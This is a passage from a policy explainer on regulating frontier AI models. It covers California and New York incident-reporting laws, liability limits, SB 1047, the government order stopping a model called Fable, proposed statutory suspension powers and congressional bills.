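Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, but it does not require an outside audit. The attorney general can seek at most $1 million for each violation, so bad publicity is probably a greater deterrent to a company with billions in revenue.

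New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

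Neither state can therefore use these laws to block a dangerous model, but both can penalize a company for hiding what it knows. The laws set the same rules for open and closed models, but in practice the duty to report incidents affects hosts more. A host may discover from its logs that its model helped cause a disaster, while a company that published the weights might learn of it only from the news.

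### Making companies pay for harm

Governments can also leave release decisions to the company and make it liable for damage its model causes. CFG favours liability because it gives developers a reason to solve safety problems before they push for greater capability.

Keeping a model closed makes it easier for a court to decide who was at fault. A provider keeps records, controls the safeguards and can repair them, so judges can ask what the provider knew and how it responded. The families suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting are asking these questions. The developer of an open model can argue that whoever removed the safeguards caused the harm. If courts accept this argument, liability will give companies a reason to publish a dangerous model instead of hosting it.

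A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to assess them before release, hire outside auditors, and keep the ability to shut down every copy they controlled. Some duties would also have covered versions that other people had altered. CFG notes that if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 30% of the model's development cost.

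Developers of open models objected that they could not take responsibility for what other people did with their weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it singled out models by their cost and size, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the idea of a published safety plan but dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement.

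Liability works badly for the largest disasters, because no company can pay more than it has. A safeguard that lowered the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $1 billion a year to society. But if the company could pay at most $100 billion and expected to win half of such cases in court, the safeguard would save it only $50 million a year in expected damages, and a company that cared only about its own losses would spend no more than that on it.

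Liability should work much better for common harms such as fraud than for catastrophes, because a company can afford the damages and victims can often show what happened. Unlike licensing, it does not require officials to predict which safeguards will be needed. But it cannot replace a power to stop a release that could kill thousands of people.

### Stopping a release by letter or by statute

Anthropic agrees that the government should have such a power. In its June 12 statement, it objected to how the government had used it and asked for a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. Days earlier, Dario Amodei had proposed letting the government block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism.

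The best argument for acting by letter is speed. Commerce stopped Fable three days after launch. Kessler told Congress that an "is informed" letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications. If Amazon had found a reliable way to disable hospitals, most people would have wanted the government to act before a hearing.

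But nobody had agreed in advance what would make a model too dangerous. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites the journalist Shakeel Hashim's criticism that the order rested on no formal test or threshold. Other companies therefore could not tell how to avoid the same treatment. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard consistently would halt almost every new release, because every company's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks. That seems right, since testers regularly break those safeguards.

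Members of both parties raised similar worries at the July hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation does not necessarily mean more security.

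A statute could keep the speed and still prevent some of the errors. Europe's emergency power shows one way, though it depends on a likely breach of the AI Act and would not cover a danger that the Act's drafters overlooked. An American law could let officials suspend a model immediately, provided that they:

- give the company written reasons and the evidence behind them
- check whether other available models can do the same thing
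- lift the suspension after a fixed period unless independent testers confirm the danger
- allow a quick appeal to a court

The second condition would probably have prevented the Fable shutdown. Anthropic reported on the evening of the order that other public models could find the same flaws. Under the third condition, the decision would have rested on technical grounds within weeks, even if officials had been right to act first.

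Congress has produced several drafts but passed no law. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a revolt against the draft by unions, consumer groups and House Democrats.

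Senators were discussing stronger powers by September. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could also stop the release of unsafe models, and that the draft would override state laws. Such a law would be stronger than California's and New York's in the cases it covered. But if it replaced them and a later administration chose not to use it, neither the federal government nor those states would be enforcing such requirements.

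Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who are from opposing parties, pressed for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). In October Maria Cantwell, a leading Democrat on technology policy, proposed a framework that includes a role for federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes the lack of consensus partly to Trump's continued opposition to regulation.
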